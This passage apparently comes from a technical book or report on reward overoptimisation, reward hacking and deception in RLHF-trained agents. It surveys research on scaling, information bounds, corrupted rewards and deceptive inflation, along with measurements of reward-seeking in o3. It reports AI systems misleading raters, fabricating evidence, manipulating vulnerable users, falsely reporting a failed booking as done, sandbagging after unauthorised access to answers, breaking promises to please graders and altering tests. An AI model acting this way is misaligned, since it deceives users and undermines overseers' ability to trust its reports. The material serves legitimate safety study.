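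Surprisingly, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. The penalty only made the policy stop changing sooner, which developers could also achieve by ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

They also used their formula to estimate what happens if developers keep collecting new labels and refitting the reward model, as in step 5 of the training loop. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward is higher by βd log k than with a single round. Refitting therefore offsets some of the decline that β describes, but does not change α. They did not test this estimate by running several rounds.

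These results show only how training widens the gap between the rater's score and the reward model's output (the white cloth in the kitchen robot example). They don't measure the gap between the intention and the score (the dishes in the cupboard). The gold model both labelled the data and scored the outcome, so the labels were right by definition. With human labels, the intended objective could start to fall earlier than these curves suggest.

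### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad and colleagues derived one in 2026 from a simple model of the problem.

In their model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response suitable with probability p. People, or a gold model, compare M pairs of responses, chosen without advance knowledge of the rewards. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can use the comparisons however it likes, as long as its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K. Its average gain then satisfies

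gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The proof gives one limit for the KL budget and another for the data.

The limit from the budget uses a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old policy. Let R be the reward of the chosen response, and let f = t(R − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy, R is just a draw from the normal distribution, so the average of exp(f) is exp(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes

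t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, so we can choose t = √(2K)/σ, which minimises the right-hand side and gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit from the data starts by counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Nobody has judged the others, so the policy can expect only μ from them. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the amount by which the best suitable judged response beats μ (or zero, if none does). The largest of several numbers is no greater than their sum, so the average of exp(tZ) is at most

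1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2)

The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms therefore gives

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits hold, so the smaller one is binding.

The upper limit on the gain rises slowly with more data because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. If every response suits every prompt (p = 1), the limit is 4.2 standard deviations with 3,000 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. If only one response in a thousand suits a given prompt, the limit with 300,000 comparisons is 3.6.

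The formula also suggests that the KL budget, which limits how far the policy can move, should grow with log(pM). For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, log(pM) is about 13. A smaller budget gives up some of the possible gain, while a larger one can't raise the maximum gain and makes it easier for the policy to exploit the proxy.

#### The same bound for graded scores

Aouad and colleagues studied comparisons, but the part of their proof about data depends only on how many responses were judged, not on the judgments themselves. A similar bound should therefore hold for graded scores. Replacing the 2M responses in M comparisons with N graded runs gives a ceiling of σ√(2 log(1 + pN)). For 300,000 grades and p = 1, the ceiling is 5.0 standard deviations, even if every grade were exact.

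Five-point grades can fall far short of this. Suppose raters are perfectly accurate and give a 5 to the best fifth of runs. Under the same assumptions, the policy can do no better than pick a run graded 5, and these runs average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, however many runs are graded. If raters gave a 5 only to the best run in a thousand, their average would be 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Comparisons have no such limit because they can rank excellent runs against each other, but they require many judgements. Comparing every pair of 775 responses takes about 300,000 comparisons, and the best of 775 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

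#### The test with a larger gold model

In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They optimised by best-of-n, and also by reweighting the sampled responses as an ideal policy with a KL penalty would. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation.

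This peak followed a straight line in √(log M), with an R² of 97% to 99% when the labels always matched the gold model. When the researchers added random errors that changed about a third of the labels, R² was about 95% to 96%.

The experiment clearly shows that gains slow down as data accumulate, but it gives little basis for choosing √(log M) over log M. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, R² was 99.2% for √(log M), 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M). The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the curve may partly reflect the variety of prompts and not just the number of comparisons.

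The experiment also departed from the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes that a judgement about one response carries no information about any other, so the policy gains nothing from responses nobody has judged. But the test prompts were all new, so every gain came from generalising. The result therefore supports the shape of the law but not the mechanism in the proof. The assumption that rewards are normally distributed was also only roughly right. On the four test prompts that the researchers examined, the rewards for poor responses stretched further below the average than those for good responses did above it.

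The theory doesn't explain why gold reward falls after its peak either. The proof that a policy can come close to the ceiling uses an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected gold reward given the data. Optimising that proxy harder never lowers the gold reward on average, and the gain levels off when the information runs out. The decline in Gao and colleagues' curves must come from fitted proxies being worse than this ideal. Finding the peak also required the gold reward, which a developer working with human raters doesn't have. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with real policy training as future work.

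### When rare errors are enormous

The square-root law for the KL budget depends on rewards being normally distributed. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a tiny KL budget can allow an enormous rise in the model's output. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

Kwa and colleagues proved this by constructing such a policy. It behaves exactly like the starting policy most of the time, but with probability c/x it produces a run whose error exceeds x. That adds at least about c to the average output. Suppose errors above 1,000 points occur once in a billion runs, and errors above 100,000 once in 10¹⁵ runs. The table shows two ways to raise the average output by at least 5 points.

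| Size of error the policy seeks | How often it produces one | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 0.5% of runs | 0.07 |
| Above 100,000 | 0.005% of runs | 0.001 |

When the reward model's errors have heavy tails, a policy that seeks larger errors can change less and still achieve the same rise in the model's average output. If true quality has light tails, a policy that has barely changed can't be much better than the starting policy. The reward model's average output can therefore rise without limit while the real gain shrinks to zero. If the outputs were instead normally distributed, the average could rise by at most σ√(2K), where σ is their standard deviation and K is the KL divergence from the starting policy. With a standard deviation of 1, a 5-point rise would then need a KL divergence of at least 12.5.

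Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy in the theorem is no worse than the initial policy. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely move the policy a long way, in which case quality might improve. An agent that learns from its own runs would also have to come across a one-in-a-billion run before training could make it more common. The researchers are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the output is very high, a policy at its KL limit loses little output by giving up quality, and can use the KL divergence this frees to reach larger errors.

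A bounded reward function can't have heavy tails, so developers who work with graded scores could cap the model's output at the top grade. In the earlier example of 1,000 kinds of run, the model gave 5.2 to one kind that should have scored 1. With a cap of 5, that kind would tie with the 200 kinds that should score 5. Under a very weak KL penalty, it would then make up about one run in 201 instead of nearly all of them. A cap doesn't help when a bad run gets the highest output but is still within the scale, as with the white cloth, which got 4.9. A cap can also do harm where real outcomes have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that would ignore very large gains and losses if its reward were capped.

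They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for text. One model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 responses written by a chat model, but the evidence was ambiguous on random strings of text. They also searched for strings with the highest possible scores from this model. Using the best string 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, so it was useless to an optimiser. The tests cover two fairly small models, and a stronger search might find higher scores.

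#### Errors that depend on quality

With light-tailed scores like these, weakening the KL penalty should keep raising true quality, but Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is because their theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, and these errors probably were not.

In an example from the paper, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is exactly right about runs whose quality is below −1 or above 1. For runs in between, it adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so it doesn't overrate runs on average at any level of quality. The next table, calculated from these assumptions, shows the average quality of the selected runs as selection gets stricter.

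| Model's output is at least | Average quality of selected runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.32 |

Stricter selection makes the chosen runs worse, because very high outputs come mostly from middling runs that the reward model overrates by chance. As selection gets stricter still, the average slowly rises again, but it never exceeds 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better runs within the middling range need smaller errors to reach a high output.) A reward model that is least accurate about mediocre runs is therefore enough to cause overoptimisation, even without heavy tails or a systematic bias.

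### When the optimiser is nearly perfect

The experiments stop at moderate optimisation. Theorists have asked what happens when an agent can find almost the best possible outcome under its reward model.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked how rarely an agent's values must differ from people's to rule out disaster. They call a value function catastrophic if optimising it ever more strongly, by any method, drives the value people get down to its minimum. In one example, an agent sets two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash. If people consider no outcome perfect, one error of this kind is enough to make the agent's value function catastrophic, however many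 outcomes there are.

If people consider some outcomes perfect, and the agent's scale has the same maximum, a bad outcome can only tie with any perfect outcome the agent scores correctly, as with the cap on grades. To rank a bad outcome above all the others, the agent must therefore be wrong about every perfect outcome as well as the bad one. These results concern the worst value function that could pass a test. They show that a low error rate alone does not make it safe for an agent to optimise without limit, but not that training would tend to produce the fatal error.

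#### The definition of catastrophe and its conditions

The information bound that Marklund and colleagues proved in March 2026 concerns average outcomes instead. In an earlier example, it implied that designers would need about a million grades to specify a safe objective. The bound's meaning depends on the paper's definition of catastrophe, which uses two reference levels.

The *contemporary value* is the best average result that a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or the designers' wishes. For instance, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but does little damage. The *primordial value* is what the designers get, on average, from a fully capable agent that maximises a reward function unrelated to their wishes. Such an agent rearranges the world for an arbitrary purpose, so Marklund and colleagues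 expect the result to be close to worthless. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels. An agent that does no worse than the robot on the floor is therefore not catastrophic, even if it is far from optimal.

The theorem applies under these conditions:

1. The reward depends only on the outcome, and the designers fix the reward function before the agent learns about its environment.
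2. The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under that function.
3. Which outcomes the agent can bring about is independent of what the designers want.
4. The values of different outcomes, or of different groups of similar outcomes, are independent of each other.

The paper's simplest case shows why the requirement becomes so large. Suppose each outcome is randomly assigned to one of 1,000 groups. Circumstances will put just one group within the agent's reach, and the designers don't know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the reward function ranks highest. For the agent to perform acceptably on average, the top-ranked outcome must be acceptable in enough of the 1,000 groups. If this takes 2.3 bits of information per group, as in the earlier example, the reward function needs 2,300 bits, most of them for groups the agent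 will never reach.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid this trick once they knew of it, but the theorem is about the number of such tricks, which is too large to list in advance.

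#### Limited capability can be safe and useful

The same paper proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. Suppose the agent starts from the best uninformed policies and shifts towards those with higher modelled reward, under a KL penalty. Then even if the reward function can carry very little information about the designers' wishes, some reward function and some strength of optimisation will let the agent do better than the contemporary value.

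The proof uses a reward function that equals a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent random noise. At the start of optimisation, true performance rises at a rate of η times the variance in true value among the starting policies, which is positive whenever some of those policies are better than others. Stronger optimisation may later reverse this gain and cause a catastrophic loss, in which case true performance rises and then falls, as in Gao and colleagues' curves.

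The proof doesn't fully support the paper's summary that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes". The theorem guarantees some improvement, which may be tiny. It shows that a suitable reward function exists, but not that one fitted to people's grades would be suitable, and it doesn't establish where developers should stop optimising. The proof also assumes independent noise, whereas a fitted reward model has systematic errors, as in the wet floor example.

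#### How realistic are the assumptions?

Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward function as the agent works, which would deal with failures like the white cloth. Updating helps less if the first failure is irreversible, as a blackout might be.

The condition that reward depends only on outcomes is less restrictive than it sounds. The rubric that Lee and colleagues used for robots grades only the final state, so it meets the condition exactly. In this theory, an outcome can be the whole record of what the agent observes, so the condition also covers raters who watch the entire run. The main exception is training an agent to imitate people's actions, which evaluates the actions directly.

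The assumption of a near-perfect optimiser is the furthest from current practice. Developers usually stop training early or keep the policy close to its starting point, then deploy the agent without further learning. The paper says that its results apply to any objective that modern industrial training produces, but it also says in its conclusion that agents trained this way do not explicitly optimise such an objective once deployed, and it leaves open when they are safe. The theorem therefore describes where increasing capability could lead if nothing else changed, and is not a forecast for a particular system.

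The third condition is doubtful in places people built for their own use. A kitchen has racks within reach of the sink and cupboards that fit the plates, so good outcomes are easier to bring about than arbitrary ones. If this is generally true, designers may need to supply less information than the bound requires.

#### The revised definition

Later in 2026, Marklund and colleagues proposed a different definition of catastrophe. An early version of the March paper had used the idea of a capable agent with an unrelated goal, which they now call "problematic" because whether it describes a catastrophe depends on what such an agent would manage to do. The change affects whether falling below the threshold should be called a catastrophe, but not the mathematics of the information bound.

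The new definition has two reference values of its own. The *baseline value* is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events unrelated to people's wishes, which the paper makes precise as the one with the shortest description as a computer program. In the video game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, this could be a world of randomly chosen blocks, or one that is entirely empty. Performance is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

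performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

The number η measures how much the agent destroys of what people have built up. In the paper's small grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. The definition depends somewhat on the programming language, and the paper contains no theorem about when agents will perform this badly.

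In the kitchen example, the definition distinguishes between failures that would look the same on a falling reward curve. A robot that hides dirty dishes in the cupboard leaves the kitchen slightly worse than if it had stayed off, so its performance is η-catastrophic only for a very small η. For an η near 1, it would have to leave the room as if nobody had ever arranged it for cooking.

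## Can the agent mislead its raters, or come to aim at the score itself?

An agent can mislead a rater without intending anything: its action causes the rater's mistake, and training makes that action more common because it raises the grade. A robot misleads its rater in this way when it pushes dirty dishes into a cupboard, but not when a tired rater overlooks a stain.

An early case appears in OpenAI's June 2017 announcement of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts on video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

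### When the reward signal itself is wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalised such errors. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and the agent receives only the observed one. A sensor fault or a software bug can make the two differ in some states.

Suppose the kitchen robot gets its reward from a camera, and sunlight on the charging dock makes the camera report a 5 whenever the robot parks there. A standard algorithm learns to park. Everitt and colleagues found that standard methods do badly even when they are designed to allow for corrupt rewards. The dock example shows why, because the robot would get the same readings whether parking was really as good as cleaning the kitchen or the camera was wrong. Parking again doesn't settle which is true, since the new reading comes from the same camera in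 the same sunlight.

The paper examines two possible remedies. One is to give the agent richer data, such as human demonstrations or rewards from a few supervised states, which can sometimes completely remove the effect of a systematic sensor error. In the kitchen, a second camera on the opposite wall could show that nothing has changed when the robot parks.

The other is to make the agent optimise less strongly by choosing at random among high-scoring options. Suppose the robot can end its run in 1,000 different states, and five of them give a false top reading. If it always picks the state with the highest reading, it may end up in a false one every time. If it picks at random from the 100 states with the highest readings, it ends up in a false one at most 5% of the time. The drawback is that it gets the average of the top 100 instead of the best. This protection also depends on false readings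 being rare. A kitchen has many cupboards where dishes can be hidden, and if half of the 100 highest-scoring outcomes involve hidden dishes, choosing at random among them helps much less.

### Raters who see only part of the episode

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when an agent trains on scores from a rater who can't see everything and has to guess. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent can add code to a command to discard its error messages, so the rater can't tell from an empty log whether nothing went wrong or the agent hid an error.

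Their rater assigns a probability to each history that could have produced the log, then scores the episode by its average value over those histories. The rater is careful and knows that the agent may be hiding something.

The same analysis works for the kitchen. Suppose a run is worth 5 if the robot washes the dishes and 1 if it hides them dirty. A rater who sees a tidy room thinks there is a 10% chance that the dishes are hidden, so they score the run 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. When the robot washes the dishes, it drops a plate in 20% of runs. The rater sees the pieces, concludes that the robot was washing up, and correctly scores the run 3. The robot could also leave the washed plates on the counter as proof, but the clutter makes every run 0.2 worse.

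| Policy | Average true quality | Average score | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washes the dishes and puts them away | 4.6 | 4.28 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Washes the dishes and leaves them on show | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hides the dirty dishes | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 0 |

Training on these scores favours hiding the dishes, even though the rater already suspects it, because hiding always produces a tidy room while honest washing sometimes produces a visible accident. If the rater's suspicion rises above 15%, a tidy room scores less than 4.4, and leaving the dishes in view becomes the highest-scoring policy. Leaving them in view is far better than hiding them, but worse than washing them and putting them away.

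Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways in which such training can go wrong. The argument is short. For any policy,

average score − average true quality = average overestimate − average underestimate

If the policy with the highest average score is truly worse than the policy with the highest true quality, the left-hand side is larger for it, because its score is at least as high and its quality is lower. The right-hand side must then be larger too, so the overestimate is higher, the underestimate is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in the overestimate *deceptive inflation*, because the agent gains score by making the rater believe something too favourable. They call it *overjustification* when the agent gives up real quality to reduce the underestimate, as with the plates on the counter.

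The theorem assumes that the rater scores by expected value under fixed beliefs and that the reward model reproduces those scores exactly. Real raters change their beliefs as they learn. Someone who opens a cupboard and finds dirty plates will trust the next tidy room less and score it lower. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss will be, which depends on whether the agent has an easy way to hide its failures.

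### Experiments on misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in ordinary training not designed to produce deception. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared these judgements with the known right answers.

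Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and by 18.3 on the programs. If half of a model's answers are wrong both before and after training, a 24-point rise in that share adds 12 points to its approval rate, and people who measured progress by approval would think the model had improved at the task.

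The models used fairly ordinary methods. When answering questions, they invented evidence or chose it selectively, and made consistent but false arguments. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

To check whether the imperfect reward had caused this or any training would have, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward, which the model earned only if its answer was right or its program passed all the tests. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, this was because nothing had rewarded good explanations, and evaluators who read a poor explanation tended to answer "unsure". The comparison supports the researchers' conclusion that the earlier models had learned to exploit human weaknesses from the imperfect reward. It also shows that evaluators made the opposite error,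 undervaluing correct answers that came with weak explanations, just as the rater in the kitchen undervalues clean plates inside a closed cupboard.

The time limit affects how widely these numbers apply. An evaluator with a whole afternoon would have caught more of the errors. But developers who need thousands of scores usually can't pay for an afternoon on each one, so a limit of a few minutes is a reasonable match for how they collect them.

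#### Feedback from the users themselves

Users of a product also give scores, for instance by clicking a thumbs-up button. Unlike paid raters, they talk with the agent they grade, so it can influence their mood and beliefs. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical uses such as emotional support and help with bookings. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. For example, a booking assistant could earn approval by telling the user that a failed booking had gone through.

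More surprisingly, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An example with invented ratings between 0 and 1 shows why such a small group is enough for a model to learn this.

| Policy | Vulnerable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulates nobody | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.696 |
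| Manipulates everybody | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.312 |
| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.704 |

Manipulating every user lowers the ratings sharply, so training removes it. If the agent manipulates only vulnerable users, the average rating rises by 0.008, which a developer would hardly notice. But the gain within those users' conversations is 0.4, and if something in the conversation reveals that they are vulnerable, training can reinforce the manipulation there without changing the agent's behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary checks can easily miss this, because a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

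Williams and Carroll also tried further safety training and using another language model to filter out bad answers during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

The users in this study were programs, so the experiment shows what training does when some users reward manipulation, but it does not establish how many real users would.

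### GPT-4o in April 2025

A few months later, a failure of this general kind occurred in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes someone who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and received them.

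In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI announced that it had gone back to an earlier version of the model. It had already been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to shape the model's behaviour, but it said that this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

In a second post, in early May, OpenAI said it had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, in effect a grade on a two-point scale. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' clicks can favour agreeable answers.

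OpenAI did not publish the reward weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how two changes that are harmless separately can together favour flattery. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for a frank answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, users' clicks score them 0.5 and 0.8 respectively, and the new total is the main reward plus half the click score. The frank answer still scores higher, at 1.05 to 1.0. But if memory lets the model tailor its flattery to the user, and this raises the click score for flattery to 0.95, the flattering answer's total rises to 1.075 and it wins. With memory alone, the frank answer would have stayed ahead because clicks would not have counted towards the reward.

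Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly "off", but OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery, and none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because the numbers were positive. The trial could hardly have revealed the problem, since OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and a model that has learned to win clicks will do better on that measure.

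The company said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, add evaluations for flattery, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when its metrics are good. The last change is probably the most useful, because it lets the company overrule the reward signal using outside evidence. Long-term satisfaction is harder to win with empty praise than a click is, but it is still the user's own judgement, and someone whom a model has flattered into a bad decision may stay satisfied for a long time.

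This episode is weaker evidence about what user feedback does than the experiments are, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no test that separated their effects.

Cases from 2026 mostly involve automatic graders, and some look more deliberate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude Mythos models got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. On METR's standard set-up, this model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model so far.

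### Does the agent want the score?

The earlier sections support the claim that training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, which is separate from the claim that these agents want high scores. A robot can hide dishes because doing so has earned high scores, even if nothing in its network represents a rater or a grade.

The difference matters once the developers correct a mistake. Suppose raters start opening the cupboards, and runs with hidden dishes now get a 1. If the robot only has a habit of using cupboards, these scores will remove the habit. If it works out what raters check, it may learn that they now check the cupboards and hide the dishes in the oven instead.

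#### The argument that reward is not the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against assuming that trained agents pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. An agent trained to eat pizza, for instance, would have to choose the reward over the pizza.

The argument rests on what the training algorithm does with the reward. In *policy-gradient* methods, the family that trains most language models, the update after an action is roughly

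change in the network = step size × (return − usual return) × (direction that makes the action more probable)

The return is only a multiplier that sets how strongly the update reinforces whatever computation led to the action. The network need not receive the return as an input or represent it. If the robot washed a plate because its camera showed a dirty plate, a high return strengthens the link between dirty plates and washing. On this view, reward shapes the agent much as a breeder shapes a line of dogs, and the agent need not care about reward, just as the dogs need not care about the breeder's standards.

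Turner later added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient training. It doesn't cover systems that search for high reward while they run, such as best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling is designed to select the answer the reward model scores highest, even if the language model that writes the answers doesn't aim for a high score.

The argument shows that training on reward doesn't automatically create a desire for reward, but such an aim could still develop. If a model reasons about what the grader will check and this leads to higher-scoring answers, the update strengthens that reasoning, just as it strengthens the link between dirty plates and washing. So the outcome depends on whether the agent ever has such thoughts and whether they raise its score. A small network that controls a robot arm probably never has them, but a language model might, because it has read about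 reinforcement learning, graders and test suites before its training on rewards begins.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, combine the two considerations in one framework. A pattern of thought becomes influential if it leads to behaviour that training selects, and also if it was likely to arise in the first place. Scores can't distinguish between motives that produce the same high-scoring behaviour, so which of them prevails depends on how likely each was to arise. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the case for expecting reward-seeking is that it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning. The same is true of several related goals, so an agent that aims to do well in training may not be aiming at reward in particular.

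### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure the motive directly. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is a looser standard than Turner's, because it comes in degrees and covers a model that does what the grader rewards only as a means to another end, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

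If behaviour depends on such beliefs, changing the beliefs should change the behaviour. But writing "the grader prefers X" in the prompt does not work well, because the model may disbelieve it, or recognise a test and choose the answer that makes it look well behaved. The researchers therefore trained the belief into the model with *synthetic document finetuning*. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and textbook pages, that treated an invented fact as true, then trained the model under study on them. The documents described what various parties prefer but never showed an AI acting on those preferences.

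A single belief turned out to be hard to interpret. Suppose the documents establish that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code, and the model starts using them. It may be pleasing the grader, or it may have concluded that users must like double quotation marks as well. So the researchers always set two parties against each other and trained two copies of the model:

1. One copy learned that the grader prefers style f and the developer prefers its opposite.
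2. The other copy learned the reverse.
3. Both copies did the same tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used style f.

The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers it) − (rate of f when the developer prefers it)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The parties were an OpenAI code grader, OpenAI's leadership, users of coding assistants and, as a control, an invented European law on code style.

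#### Results from OpenAI's o3

The researchers applied this to four saved versions, or *checkpoints*, from a single run that trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Each checkpoint required 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of parties and two directions. Over 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This is the best evidence that the change concerned the grader, since a model that had only become better at absorbing documents should have responded more to all the parties. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and smaller or uncertain on some of the other evaluations.

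Using the wrong quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then could complete its task only by using that tool. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

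| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues usually compare odds instead of percentages, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change. The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief for the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high for the late one. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

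The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. The model may have been acting all along as if finishing were what counted, which was usually true in its training. In some transcripts, which the researchers picked as illustrations, the model described the conflict between the two parties and then sided with the grader.

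#### How well does the measurement work?

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then tested whether the gap showed which party each version was trained to please. On short Python tasks, it did for all three. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that version, and note that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. This explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the result.

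A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the test files. On a choice between two ways of writing a list, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood already had the impression that the Kimi model had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training seems to have taught these models something more general than that one way of cheating.

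The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The trend comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on documents could change a model in ways unrelated to the grader. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model could mean either that the model has none or that the training on documents did not work.

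This last problem affects the one outside replication so far. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its training on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, the effect may be specific to OpenAI's run, or the method may not transfer easily. The result is a good reason not to assume that the o3 trend holds for training in general.

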